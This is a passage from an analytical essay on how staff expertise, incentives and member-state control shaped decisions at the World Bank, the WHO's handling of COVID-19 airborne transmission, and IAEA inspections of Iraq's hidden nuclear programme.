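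Some advocates inside the Bank responded by presenting rights in economists' terms, as a means of reducing poverty. Sarfaty thought this suited the organization's culture better than a legal policy would, and she cited it as a case where turning a norm into law might not be effective. The weakness of this approach is that it makes support for rights depend on their economic effects. If a free press is worth supporting because it helps growth, a new study that finds no effect on growth removes the reason to support it.

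The incentives she described affect every profession at the Bank. An internal review in 1992 had already criticized an "approval culture" in which staff cared more about getting loans approved than about how projects turned out. A project manager with a loan to deliver, whether trained as an economist or an engineer, has little reason to raise a subject that may annoy the borrower. UBC News' *Why do organizations such as the World Bank that are devoted to* (2012), an announcement of Sarfaty's book *Values in Translation*, gives as much weight to incentives as to culture.

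### The treaty and the member governments

The Bank's founding treaty forbids it to interfere in members' political affairs and makes "only economic considerations" relevant to its decisions. These rules are a serious rival explanation because they could account for both the economists' influence and the missing policy. An advocate who recasts a right as an aid to growth may be deferring to economists, or may just be making the only kind of argument the treaty allows.

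But the treaty doesn't define "economic considerations", and the Bank's lawyers have changed their reading of it. In January 2006 the general counsel, Roberto Dañino, wrote in a legal opinion that the Bank could, and in some circumstances should, take human rights into account. The Bank still did not adopt a human rights policy, which suggests that the treaty was not the only obstacle.

The treaties of the Asian, African and Inter-American development banks contain bans on political interference similar to the World Bank's. Universal Rights Group's *The World Bank* quotes a study by the Bank itself, which found that most other development banks referred to human rights in supportive, aspirational terms, while the World Bank did so only in relation to indigenous peoples. The same critique, on openDemocracy, called the Bank a "human rights-free zone" and its legal analysis out of date. The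 Bank has since moved closer to the others with its Environmental and Social Framework, which took effect in 2018 and opens with a vision statement supporting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

This comparison weakens the legal explanation, and it also poses a problem for Sarfaty's. The regional banks employ many economists too, yet they still mentioned human rights. However, aspirational language is easy to adopt, and these banks may treat people affected by their projects no better than the World Bank does.

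Objections from member governments are harder to dismiss. Many borrowers regard questions about how they treat their citizens as interference, and their representatives sit on the Bank's Executive Board. Staff may therefore have avoided drafting a policy they expected the Board to reject. But governments disagreed. Since 1977, US law has required the American representatives at development banks to oppose most loans to governments that grossly violate human rights, and the United States is the Bank's largest shareholder.

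Corruption is a better test than human rights alone, because Bank staff once avoided it too as political. In 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, called for action against the "cancer of corruption", and economists were by then publishing estimates of how much corruption reduced investment and growth. Fighting corruption became a normal part of the Bank's work, although the treaty had not changed and corrupt governments still had seats on the Board. This supports Sarfaty's view that a subject advances at the Bank once staff can discuss it in economic terms. However, Wolfensohn's leadership explains the change equally well, and governments may object less to criticism over bribery than over political prisoners.

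*Ideas, institutions and the World Bank*, which draws on 43 interviews with senior staff, reaches a similar conclusion about social protection (such as cash payments to poor families) and fragile states. Whether either subject became prominent depended on how well it fitted the ideas that already dominated the Bank. Incentives and lending rules also mattered, and some incentives discouraged departments from working together. Both this study and Sarfaty's rely heavily on staff's accounts of their own workplace. They are good evidence of how people at the Bank argue, but weaker evidence of what the Bank would have done with different people, which no one can observe.

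### Tests of the Bank's own staff

The World Bank tested some of its staff's judgments directly for its *World Development Report 2015*, which includes a chapter on the biases of development professionals. The report's team invited 4,797 staff to take a survey, and 1,850 replied, 900 at headquarters in Washington and 950 in country offices. Banuri and colleagues later published two of the survey's experiments with results from the Department for International Development (DFID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. They counted 2,053 replies from the Bank, including anyone who had answered at least one question, and 825 from DFID.

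One experiment repeated a test by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Bank staff read that a disease would infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. Half were told that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other half read about the same treatments described in terms of deaths, with 8,000 people certain to die under the first. The certain option was chosen by 75 percent of staff when it was described in lives saved, but by only 34 percent when it was described in deaths.

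The two descriptions were not quite equivalent, because the first omitted what would happen to the people who were not saved. Still, staff behaved much like the students in the original 1981 experiment. When the description changed from lives saved to deaths, the share choosing the gamble rose from 28 to 78 percent among the students and from 22 to 65 percent among Bank and DFID staff combined.

A second experiment tested whether staff read numbers differently when the subject was politically sensitive. Some saw a study of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers in a study of whether minimum wages help the poor. One minimum-wage version used the table below without the last column, which staff had to work out themselves.

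| | Places where the poorest gained income | Places where they lost income | Share where they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the minimum wage | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not raise it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Judged by the percentages, minimum wages did harm, but a quick reader may notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that they helped. In another version, the researchers swapped the column labels so that the data favored minimum wages. They did the same with the skin cream.

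Across both organizations, 65 percent of staff interpreted the skin cream data correctly, but only 45 percent interpreted the minimum wage data correctly, which is worse than guessing. Staff also rated their views on income inequality from 1 to 10. When the data showed that minimum wages hurt the poor, the strongest supporters of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people in the middle of the scale. When the data showed that minimum wages helped, the strongest supporters of income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly than the middle group. Views on inequality made no difference to how staff read the skin cream data.

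Banuri and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to ideology, but their measure of ideology can explain only part of it. The effects of ideology were modest and ran in opposite directions in the two minimum-wage versions, so they should largely cancel out in the average. The minimum-wage text also described a messier study, with local governments instead of patients, which may have made the question harder for everyone.

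People with economics degrees were about 7 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly, whichever labels they saw, but the minimum-wage labels reduced their accuracy about as much as other people's. Bank and DFID staff did not differ significantly, and neither did staff at headquarters and in country offices. For the framing experiment, Banuri and colleagues report that economists were about as likely as others to choose the gamble, but not whether the wording affected them less.

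These results seem to reflect biases that people in general have. A 2018 World Bank brief, *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases*, describes policy professionals as subject to cognitive biases "like everyone else". Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, called the tests replications of well-known results and said they did not mean the organizations themselves were biased.

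In a professionally homogeneous staff, colleagues who share beliefs will tend to misread the same evidence. The Bank's review process made such mistakes harder to catch. According to the chapter, staff could mostly nominate the reviewers of their own proposals, and they tended to pick sympathetic colleagues who might later need the favor returned. The chapter suggested adding an anonymous reviewer, drawn at random from people who knew enough about the subject.

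Discussion can help even within one profession. At a retreat for DFID economists, 81 participants answered the questions alone in the morning, and 39 pairs discussed them in the afternoon. Accuracy on the data question rose by 12 percent, although seeing the question a second time may have helped. The effect of describing outcomes as deaths did not shrink. Nobody compared these pairs with pairs from two different professions, which would have been a more useful test for a secretariat.

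### What staff expected poor people to think

The chapter's comparison of staff with poor people comes closer to showing a shared outlook among staff. The team surveyed residents of Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima and asked Bank staff to predict the answers of the poorest third. Forty-two percent of staff predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would say vaccines are dangerous because they can cause sterility. Only 11 percent of the poor residents surveyed there held that view.

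The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them can't be read directly. The 42 percent is the share of staff who expected a majority to agree, not their estimate of how many would. About two in five staff were therefore wrong about what most poor people in Nairobi believed, and the rest were right.

Staff also expected poor people to feel more helpless and less in control of their futures than poor people reported feeling. The poorest third gave much the same answers as richer residents of the same cities. Staff who worked on poverty predicted these answers no better than those who did not, and staff in country offices did no better than staff in Washington. The chapter describes this as a shared mental model that direct exposure to poverty had not corrected.

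Professional training is only one possible source of that model. Bank staff are also richer and better educated than most people, and the researchers did not ask a comparison group, such as Nairobi shopkeepers or accountants in Washington, to make the same predictions. The chapter suggests wealth as an explanation for another result. Staff became less willing to drive 45 minutes to save $50 on a watch as the price of the watch rose, while Nairobi residents' answers to a similar question about a phone did not vary with its price. Other well-off people respond much as Bank staff did.

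Shared assumptions did affect a project in an older case from Lesotho, which the chapter takes from the anthropologist James Ferguson. Planners assumed that owners would sell their cattle if they had better markets and breeds. They fenced off grassland for commercially minded farmers. Within a year people had cut the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the association manager's office. Local people valued owning cattle above having cash, which the planners had not expected. An anthropologist on the planning team might well have noticed this preference, but an economist who had asked the herders might have noticed it too.

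A final experiment supports the point about incentives. Staff imagined running a $500 million forest program undermined by a new government's plans for a hydropower dam. On average, they put their likelihood of spending the rest of the money at 40 percent if 30 percent was already spent, and at 49 percent if 70 percent was already spent. They thought their colleagues were more likely than they were to keep spending. The chapter interprets this as a sign of a social norm at the Bank in favor of continuing to spend on failing projects. If so, staff probably learned the norm at work rather than at university.

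### Does research shape loan conditions?

Economists could also set the Bank's agenda through its research, which supplies the ideas that staff in other departments turn into loans. *Power, ideas, and World Bank conditionality* (Cormier and Manger, 2022) compares more than 13,000 loan conditions with nearly 35,000 of the Bank's research papers from 1985 to 2014. It measures how much of the research and the loan conditions concerned each subject, using topic models, software that finds words that often occur together. The researchers supply keywords to start each topic. A trade topic, for example, might start from "tariff" and "import" and pick up related words from the documents.

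They then tested whether shifts in the Bank's research and policy priorities predicted which subjects appeared in loan conditions, after controlling for the borrower's circumstances and for international politics. The shifts explained the conditions at least as well as the usual measures of donors' interests and borrowers' needs did. This finding contradicts critics who say the Bank's new ideas are mostly rhetoric.

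"At least as well" may be a low standard. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (Cormier and Manger 2020), an earlier conference paper that used a different method, found that borrowers' characteristics explained very little about the subjects of their loan conditions. Of these, only low-income status made a substantial difference. The year of the loan accounted for up to 50 percent of the relative prevalence of topics. That figure does not measure the effect of research, because a new Bank president, a change of government in Washington or a financial crisis would also affect all the loans in a given year.

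The direction of influence is uncertain too. Bank economists may write about education because the Bank has begun lending more for schools, or management may push research and lending toward education at the same time. Other researchers can't fully check the results for the early years because the public data omits 205 projects, nearly all from the 1980s, whose conditions the Bank keeps confidential.

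The earlier paper shows that the Bank's doctrine changed even under economists' influence. Conditions on freeing trade and finance had largely disappeared by the early 2000s, while those on health, education and governance had become much more common. Privatization remained prominent. But the Bank applied each new set of priorities to nearly all its borrowers, with little regard for their differences. A central group of researchers setting the agenda would easily explain this uniformity, but strong management would also produce it.

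*Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan, 2020) found that countries politically closer to the United States received fewer World Bank loan conditions, covering fewer policy areas. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) measured how stringently conditions were worded. It found little evidence that powerful members generally influenced stringency, which was instead associated with staff assessments of risk. These findings are compatible if American interests affect how much the Bank asks of a country, while its staff have more say over the subjects and wording of the conditions.

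## The World Health Organization and airborne spread of COVID-19

The disputes at the IMF and the World Bank were mostly about policy, and economists could defend either side for decades. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) faced the factual question of whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spreads through the air. The WHO told the public that it did not, and didn't call the virus "airborne" on its website until December 2021. Many of the outside experts who advised the WHO had trained in hospital infection control.

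### Droplets and aerosols

People release particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk and cough. Large droplets mostly fall to the ground nearby. They can infect someone by landing in the eyes, nose or mouth, or by contaminating a surface that the person then touches. Small particles, called aerosols, float in the air. They can build up in a closed room and infect people who inhale them.

If droplets cause most infections, people should keep a metre or two apart, wash their hands and clean surfaces, and most nurses need only ordinary medical masks. If aerosols cause most infections, people three metres apart in a stuffy room can still infect each other. Ventilation, air filters and time spent indoors then matter a great deal, and health workers need respirators, which are masks that seal against the face and filter out small particles.

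It is hard to tell the two routes apart because both would cause most infections at close range. Aerosols are most concentrated near the person exhaling them. In one analysis of Chinese cases that the WHO cited, about 80 percent of clusters arose within households. But people who live together share air for hours as well as touching the same door handles, so either route could have caused those clusters.

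### What the WHO told the public

According to the public radio station WHYY, the WHO's first infection-control guidance, on 10 January 2020, advised precautions against aerosols only during certain hospital procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) traces the WHO's later statements. On 11 February the WHO's director-general told a press conference that the virus was airborne, then apologized for using "the military word" and said he had meant droplets. In a video on 28 February, the WHO said that droplets travel only about a metre. On 28 March it posted on social media that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation.

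In early 2020, Lidia Morawska, an air-quality physicist in Australia, led a group of 36 scientists who asked the WHO to change its guidance, according to Medical Xpress' *Over 100 scientists rename airborne viruses after COVID-19 mistakes* (2024). On 6 July she and Donald Milton, an American specialist in occupational medicine, published an open letter backed by 239 scientists. They wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people exhale the virus in particles small enough to stay in the air. They admitted that the evidence on the remaining steps to infection was incomplete, but thought the same was true of the evidence for droplets and surfaces.

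The next day Benedetta Allegranzi, the WHO's technical lead for infection prevention, told reporters that some evidence was emerging but that "it is not definitive" (KPBS, 2020). On 9 July the WHO published a scientific brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). The WHO now accepted that aerosols might infect people in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms but considered this unproven.

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) report in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that the WHO acknowledged on 30 April 2021 that aerosols were important, without using the word "airborne". It finally used the word on 23 December 2021, on a single web page. Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022) notes how pleased one group of researchers was by this small edit.

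Jimenez and colleagues also date the WHO's promotion of ventilation to November 2020, but the WHO had already advised people in its July brief to ventilate closed rooms and avoid crowded ones. Its practical advice to the public was therefore better than its slogans. The WHO took less account of aerosols in its advice to health workers, whom it still told to use respirators only where procedures were generating aerosols.

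### Who wrote the guidance

WHO staff relied on an outside Guidance Development Group for infection control. In June 2020 the WHO said the group met at least once a week. In August and September 2021 the WHO asked the group's members to decide whether to keep the existing advice on masks or to recommend respirators for the care of COVID-19 patients. The WHO's membership page for the group lists infectious-disease doctors, a hospital medical director, a medical microbiologist and public-health officials. One member, Mary-Louise McLaws, had studied microbiology, public health and epidemiology and specialized in infections that patients catch in hospital, according to her WHO biography.

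Greenhalgh and colleagues examined another outside group, a research and development expert panel, and considered it the main source of the WHO's position until early 2021. Most of its members were hospital clinicians with specialist training in infectious diseases. Its chair was a professor of medicine and a former president of the Canadian Infectious Disease Society. In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) wrote that the WHO's infection-control committee had several handwashing experts but nobody who specialized in airborne transmission. Critics don't always say which group they mean, so it is hard to tell who made which decision.

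The missing experts were mainly aerosol scientists, who are typically chemists and engineers. The WHO also commissioned a review of airborne transmission that appeared in March 2021. The panel's chair co-wrote the review, and none of its authors was an aerosol scientist.

There is less evidence about the WHO's own staff. The most useful source, WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024), gives the fields of nine staff members who led or supported a later project on the same subject. All nine worked in medicine, epidemiology, public health, microbiology or virology. They included Soumya Swaminathan, the chief scientist in 2020, and Maria Van Kerkhove, the technical lead on COVID-19. The other seven may have had little to do with the 2020 guidance.

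### Different standards of proof

Doctors trained in evidence-based medicine trust randomized trials most and are wary of arguments from mechanism, because many treatments that ought to work turn out not to. Aerosol scientists are more comfortable with such arguments. They can measure the particles people exhale, calculate how long they float, and conclude that someone across the room will inhale them. The WHO pointed out in its July brief that nobody knew how much virus a person had to inhale to become infected, which was a real gap in this reasoning.

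But the WHO did not require the same proof for every route. The table summarizes what it wrote in the brief about three routes.

| Route | Evidence the WHO cited | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Droplets | Most infections followed close contact | The main route |
| Surfaces | Frequent contamination near patients, but no report that directly demonstrated infection | A likely route |
| Aerosols, outside medical procedures | Viral genetic material in some air samples but no live virus, and outbreaks that aerosols might explain | Possible, but not demonstrated |

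The WHO had some grounds for treating surfaces and aerosols differently, because researchers consistently found contaminated surfaces while air samples gave mixed results. Its case for droplets was weaker than it looked, because infection at close range is equally consistent with aerosols.

Requiring researchers to collect live virus from the air was also a very demanding test. According to Jimenez and colleagues, nobody has done so for measles or chickenpox, which doctors accept as airborne. Doctors accepted that tuberculosis was airborne only in 1962, after researchers had piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected, but none did in a second group whose air was first treated with ultraviolet light. Doctors had accepted many diseases as droplet-borne without any such experiment.

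Some WHO advisers suggested that an airborne disease would spread faster than COVID-19 did, but tuberculosis is airborne and less contagious. A few weeks after the July brief, members of the expert panel published an article arguing that the evidence did not support significant airborne spread. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that the article's academic sources for the droplet theory covered only one infected family, one hospital patient whose air samples contained no virus, and one flight on which nobody caught the disease.

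### The five-micron mistake

In the July brief the WHO defined aerosols as particles smaller than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and droplets as anything larger than 5 to 10 microns. This threshold is far too low. In 1934 William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, put the boundary at about 100 microns, below which particles dry out before they can fall to the ground, and then float.

Randall and colleagues write that a 5-micron particle takes about 30 minutes to fall 1.5 metres in still air. The falling speed of such small particles is roughly proportional to the square of their diameter, so a 100-micron particle falls about 400 times as fast and lands in around five seconds. A 20-micron particle, which the WHO would have called a droplet, takes nearly two minutes. Air currents in a room can carry it much farther than a metre.

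The 5-micron figure seems to have come from research on lungs. In the 1930s and 1940s, industrial hygienists found that only particles of up to about 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold. After doctors accepted that tuberculosis was airborne, writers on public health apparently confused the size of particle that reaches the deep lung with the size that floats. Randall and colleagues inferred this from a trail of citations and did not find a text that makes the confusion explicit.

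The error probably lasted because it matched what public-health specialists already believed. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued that most infectious diseases spread by contact or by spray at short range. Scientists had recently shown that cholera and malaria, which people had long blamed on bad air, spread in other ways. Chapin also had a practical motive, writing that people could not learn to avoid contact infection while they were "firmly convinced that the air is the chief vehicle". His view became standard, and most public-health institutions classed measles as a droplet disease until the 1980s.

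Other professions kept using the correct threshold. Jimenez and colleagues found it on a web page from the occupational medicine branch of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while the CDC's infection-control guidance used 5 microns. Specialists under the same director and government were using different numbers for the same physical boundary. This is good evidence that professional background mattered, although it comes from the CDC and not the WHO.

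In 2015, a prominent WHO adviser wrote that there was "general consensus" that SARS, a related disease, was not airborne. The WHO itself described the SARS virus as airborne, so the adviser's view evidently came from elsewhere.

The peer-reviewed histories all come from one side of the dispute. Morawska and Trisha Greenhalgh helped write the article by Jimenez and colleagues, and Greenhalgh and colleagues say openly that they think the droplet theory is wrong. Readers can check the history of the threshold against old publications, but the critics' account of why the advisers resisted is more a matter of judgment.

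### Other reasons for the delay

The world was short of protective equipment in March 2020, and calling the virus airborne would have implied that every nurse treating COVID-19 patients needed a respirator. In its December 2020 mask guidance, the WHO said it considered resources and feasibility when making recommendations. But by July 2020 the CDC and its European counterpart were advising airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, with medical masks acceptable when respirators ran short. The WHO could have done the same. In Quebec, the director of public health banned respirators for most care in June 2020. The nurses' union said there was no shortage, and the health minister later confirmed that supplies were sufficient.

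Fear of legal and financial consequences may also have influenced the WHO's advice in 2020. If the WHO had called the virus airborne, hospitals might have needed special rooms, and workers might have sued employers who had given them the wrong masks. In its 2024 report the WHO listed "legal, logistic, operational and financial consequences" among the concerns about redefining airborne spread, but this doesn't show that such concerns shaped its earlier advice.

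Much of the uncertainty was real. Infections among health workers in Wuhan fell sharply after hospitals introduced full airborne precautions, but reports from elsewhere described staff who had worn medical masks and stayed healthy. This could justify the cautious wording of July 2020 but not the March post, in which the WHO said "NOT airborne" when nobody knew that for certain.

Several national and regional agencies made the same mistake. British Columbia's disease control centre told the public on 11 February 2020 that the virus was not airborne, weeks before the WHO's post. The CDC accepted airborne spread on its website in September 2020, withdrew the statement after three days, and did not acknowledge the importance of inhaled aerosols until May 2021. Some agencies probably copied the WHO, but the pattern also suggests that infection-control specialists in many organizations shared the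 same belief. Japan's authorities accepted airborne spread early, which shows that a public-health agency could avoid the mistake.

Pressure from powerful governments is a poor explanation of the WHO's position on airborne spread. The CDC's hospital precautions were stricter than the WHO's, and some early public announcements in China described the virus as airborne.

The WHO may also have found it embarrassing to accept a claim that it had called misinformation. Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, told Nature that the WHO had been reluctant to change its mind and then "reluctant to tell people" that it had. His description fits 2021 especially well, when the WHO changed its web pages without publicizing it.

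Shared training is the best explanation for the WHO's confidence in March 2020 and for the extra proof it demanded of aerosol spread. Embarrassment and worries about cost probably explain more of the delay in 2021 than training does, because the evidence for airborne spread was much stronger by then.

### The WHO's defence

May Chu, a member of the guidance group, told Nature that the WHO tends to be conservative because it wants to avoid publishing information that later proves wrong. This is a reasonable policy for an organization that advises every country, but it was also a reason to say "we don't know yet" in March 2020. The WHO also revised its advice often. Ford, Hurwitz and colleagues, a team that included WHO staff and advisers, counted 21 updates to its mask guidelines between January 2020 and October 2023.

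In the July brief, the WHO noted that its advice matched that of three medical societies, two for intensive care and one for infectious diseases. But their members have much the same training as the WHO's advisers, so their agreement adds little independent support.

A better defence is that people meant different things by "airborne". Many infection-control specialists reserved the word for diseases such as measles, which can infect people who were never in the same room as an infected person. Someone using that definition could deny that COVID-19 was airborne while accepting that people might inhale the virus at close range. But the public would not have understood the March post that way. Walter Zingg, an infectious-disease specialist who advised the WHO, told Zimmer (2024) that the old division into droplets and aerosols was "simplistic and probably not true in a way, but it served a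 purpose", which was to give people easy rules to follow.

Some people inside the WHO accepted the criticism. Swaminathan said before leaving in late 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread "much earlier".

### Staff or advisers?

The evidence of narrow expertise is much stronger for the WHO's outside advisers than for its staff, so professional homogeneity in the secretariat can't fully explain the mistake. But the staff organized the advisory groups, commissioned reviews and published the results, which gave them a good deal of influence. Health specialists choosing experts on a respiratory disease would naturally think of infectious-disease doctors, and might not realize they also needed someone who understood how air moves through a room.

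One remedy is to invite different advisers, which a secretariat's staff can do within months, whereas replacing a large part of the staff takes years. The WHO did this when it began its consultation on terminology in November 2021, but only after more than a year of public criticism. Of the 41 outside experts, 11 had engineering or physics among their listed fields, and Morawska and Milton both took part. The staff who ran the consultation were still all health specialists.

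The WHO reported that some experts in the new group held "diametrically opposed positions" on the science, and it received 523 comments on one draft. In its April 2024 report, the WHO dropped the size threshold and defined airborne transmission as infection by inhalation at any distance. It left its advice on precautions unchanged, pending further research and consultation. Including engineers and physicists helped to correct the WHO's definitions, but the group could not agree on when hospitals should pay for respirators and special rooms.

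## Nuclear inspectors and Iraq's undeclared weapons programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had many physicists and engineers, whom the WHO's advisory groups lacked. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, without discovering that Iraqi scientists were working on a weapons program in other buildings there. The inspectors' training may have made them too willing to check only what Iraq showed them, but member governments had also given them little right to see anything else.

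### Counting declared material

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most countries accept them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Each government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors verify the declaration. *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) explains that the basic method was accountancy, supported by seals and cameras.

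Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 190 kg left. If inspectors measure 188 kg, then 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", perhaps because of measurement error. The IAEA treats a discrepancy as serious if, after allowing for such error, it exceeds a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for its first bomb. That quantity is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium.

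Accountancy can't detect material that a government never declares. The IAEA also checked Iraq's declared material less often than it should have. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but each of its two reactors held less than that. The IAEA set the frequency of inspections by the amount in each reactor, so inspectors came twice a year. If it had used the national total, they would have come at least four times a year. Around the time of the Gulf War, the Iraqi government planned to seize the fuel just after an inspection and make a single bomb. Fischer thought this plan implausible, but more frequent visits would have halved the time Iraq had to carry it out.

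### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up any nuclear weapons capability. IAEA inspectors gained the right to go anywhere, interview anyone and copy any document. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, several of the officials involved recalled that inspectors had previously had access to only four locations at Tuwaitha, which had hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high.

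Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways, mainly by electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to separate the uranium atoms that a bomb needs from slightly heavier ones. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it for a more efficient one. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

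A plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was supposed to produce 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight of its planned 70 main separators were running when the war began. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's weapons, estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers who studied the captured documents in 1992 reportedly thought that Iraq was at least three years from building a weapon.

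The weapons-grade material that Iraq had declared before the war was still there, so the inspectors' accounts had been broadly right. But in July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. This was the Board's first such finding against any country since inspections began in 1959.

### Were the engineers to blame?

Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, gives some support to the idea that the inspectors' profession mattered. He argues that inspectors with an engineering background found measuring declared material more satisfying than speculating about what a government might be hiding. New staff then assumed that declared material was their whole job. Similarly, some World Bank staff derived their development goals from the data they already collected.

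Outsiders sometimes noticed the problem. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once asked his boss why inspectors checked only declared material, since a government that wanted a bomb would hardly use material it had declared. His boss tapped him on the head and told him he would understand eventually.

But people with other training made the same assumption. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised to find that even its legal office believed safeguards covered only declared material. The lawyers can't have learned this in engineering courses. They more likely picked it up either through socialization at work or from the governments they served.

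The case for a professional blind spot is stronger for enrichment methods. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in the IAEA section that trains inspectors, said in *Anna Weichselbraun on Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Ballesteros 2020) that nuclear engineers can often guess what other nuclear engineers would do. But some governments, she said, surprised the IAEA by choosing technologies it considered outmoded or inefficient. Electromagnetic separation fits this description. Davis and Kay thought experts had underestimated it partly because they ignored how much modern computer controls could improve it.

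National intelligence agencies and independent experts also overlooked the method, which suggests that any blind spot wasn't peculiar to the IAEA's staff. It could still have been a professional one, since many of these outsiders probably had technical training similar to the inspectors'. Even a better guess about Iraq's methods would have been of limited use to inspectors who couldn't enter the buildings.

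### What the law and governments allowed

The IAEA's legal mandate was broader than the inspections it carried out. Iraq's agreement covered "all" nuclear material in the country and let the IAEA request a special inspection at an undeclared site. If the government refused, the Board could order it to admit the inspectors and, if it still refused, report it to the Security Council. The IAEA had never used this power to look for hidden sites. Davis and Kay found no record of any government asking it to do so in Iraq.

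Governments had discouraged searches for secret nuclear facilities from the start. Rudolf Rometsch, an early head of the IAEA's safeguards department, recalled that negotiations in 1970 produced "a sort of dogma for field work", or even a taboo, against looking for them. Governments also nominated the inspectors, who needed the approval of the country under inspection. Staff could not officially use press reports or intelligence.

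The IAEA also had practical reasons to look only at declared sites. John Carlson, a former chair of the agency's safeguards advisory group, described them in a review of Findlay's later book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The IAEA's workload was growing quickly, and it had no good techniques for finding hidden plants. It expected that a secret program would have to take material from a declared site, where inspectors would notice the loss. Iraq got around this by extracting some of its own uranium from phosphate.

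Fischer admitted that the inspectors in Iraq may have "only worked by the book", but doubted that more curiosity would have helped them much, because the earth banks hid most of what mattered. Jacques Baute, who later ran the IAEA's Iraq office, was a little more critical in his PNNL interview, saying that public sources in the late 1980s clearly showed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium. The IAEA could have asked about this without any new legal rights, although it would have learned only part of what Iraq was doing.

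Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, called the neglect of undeclared sites a mistake of "the whole community". He and Fischer both worked for the IAEA, so they had a reason to spread the blame. Findlay, an academic, reached a fairly similar conclusion, calling the narrowing of inspections "over-determined", meaning it had more than enough causes. If he is right, a staff with fewer engineers would probably have made the same mistake.

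### Similar inspectors with new powers

More access made a difference in 1991 even though the inspectors came from the same department as before, which suggests that their training had not been the main obstacle. Demetrius Perricos, who directed operations in Iraq, insisted on drawing the new teams from the safeguards department because its inspectors already knew how to work together and measure nuclear material. The first team arrived in mid-May, and by early July the Iraqi government had admitted to the enrichment program.

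This is an imperfect test, because the teams also had American intelligence and outside specialists in weapons and enrichment. The specialists made a clear difference in at least one case. After the first inspection, a veteran of Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium during the Second World War, concluded from photographs of Tarmiya that one building was for enriching uranium to about 5 percent and the other for enriching it further. Iraq's later declaration showed that he was right. His specialty differed from that of most inspectors, but he was still a nuclear technologist. The missing knowledge was in a neighboring field, as it was when the IMF's macroeconomists ignored financial specialists.

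Expertise was sometimes useless without access to Iraqis who knew the programme. Richard Hooper, an IAEA statistician who joined the inspections, recalled that some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of an Iraqi design. The Iraqis took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes.

North Korea is a cleaner comparison because inspectors went there in 1992 under an ordinary safeguards agreement, without the special powers they had in Iraq, and too soon for new recruits to have changed the staff much. They wiped surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which the North Koreans allowed because they didn't realize how much the samples could reveal. The results did not match the country's account of its plutonium. American satellite photographs also showed that someone had covered a suspected waste site with earth and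 planted trees on it. The Board approved a special inspection, but North Korea refused it.

The legal text and the inspectors' profession had changed little since the 1980s, but the IAEA had better techniques, and governments were now willing to share intelligence and support a confrontation. This suggests that the main explanation for the failure in Iraq was member-state control, rather than the staff's training or the formal mandate. Their profession may have made the inspectors more comfortable with the limits governments set, but the evidence for even this smaller effect is mostly Findlay's interpretation. The distinction between expertise and access would also matter for inspecting AI development.

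### From accountancy to judgment

In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to add to its existing agreement with the IAEA. It requires governments to provide more information and gives inspectors access to more places. Baute warned that this is still far less than the "anytime, anywhere" access some newspapers described. In countries without the protocol, the IAEA vouches only for declared material.

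The table compares the old approach with the one the IAEA now uses in countries that have accepted the protocol.

| | Before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the declared material still in peaceful use? | Is there also any undeclared material or activity? |
| Access | Agreed points at declared facilities | Those points, plus other locations the protocol covers |
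| Information | Government declarations and inspection results | Also environmental samples, satellite images, public sources and intelligence from governments |
| Conclusion | Mostly numerical, for each facility | A judgment about the whole country |

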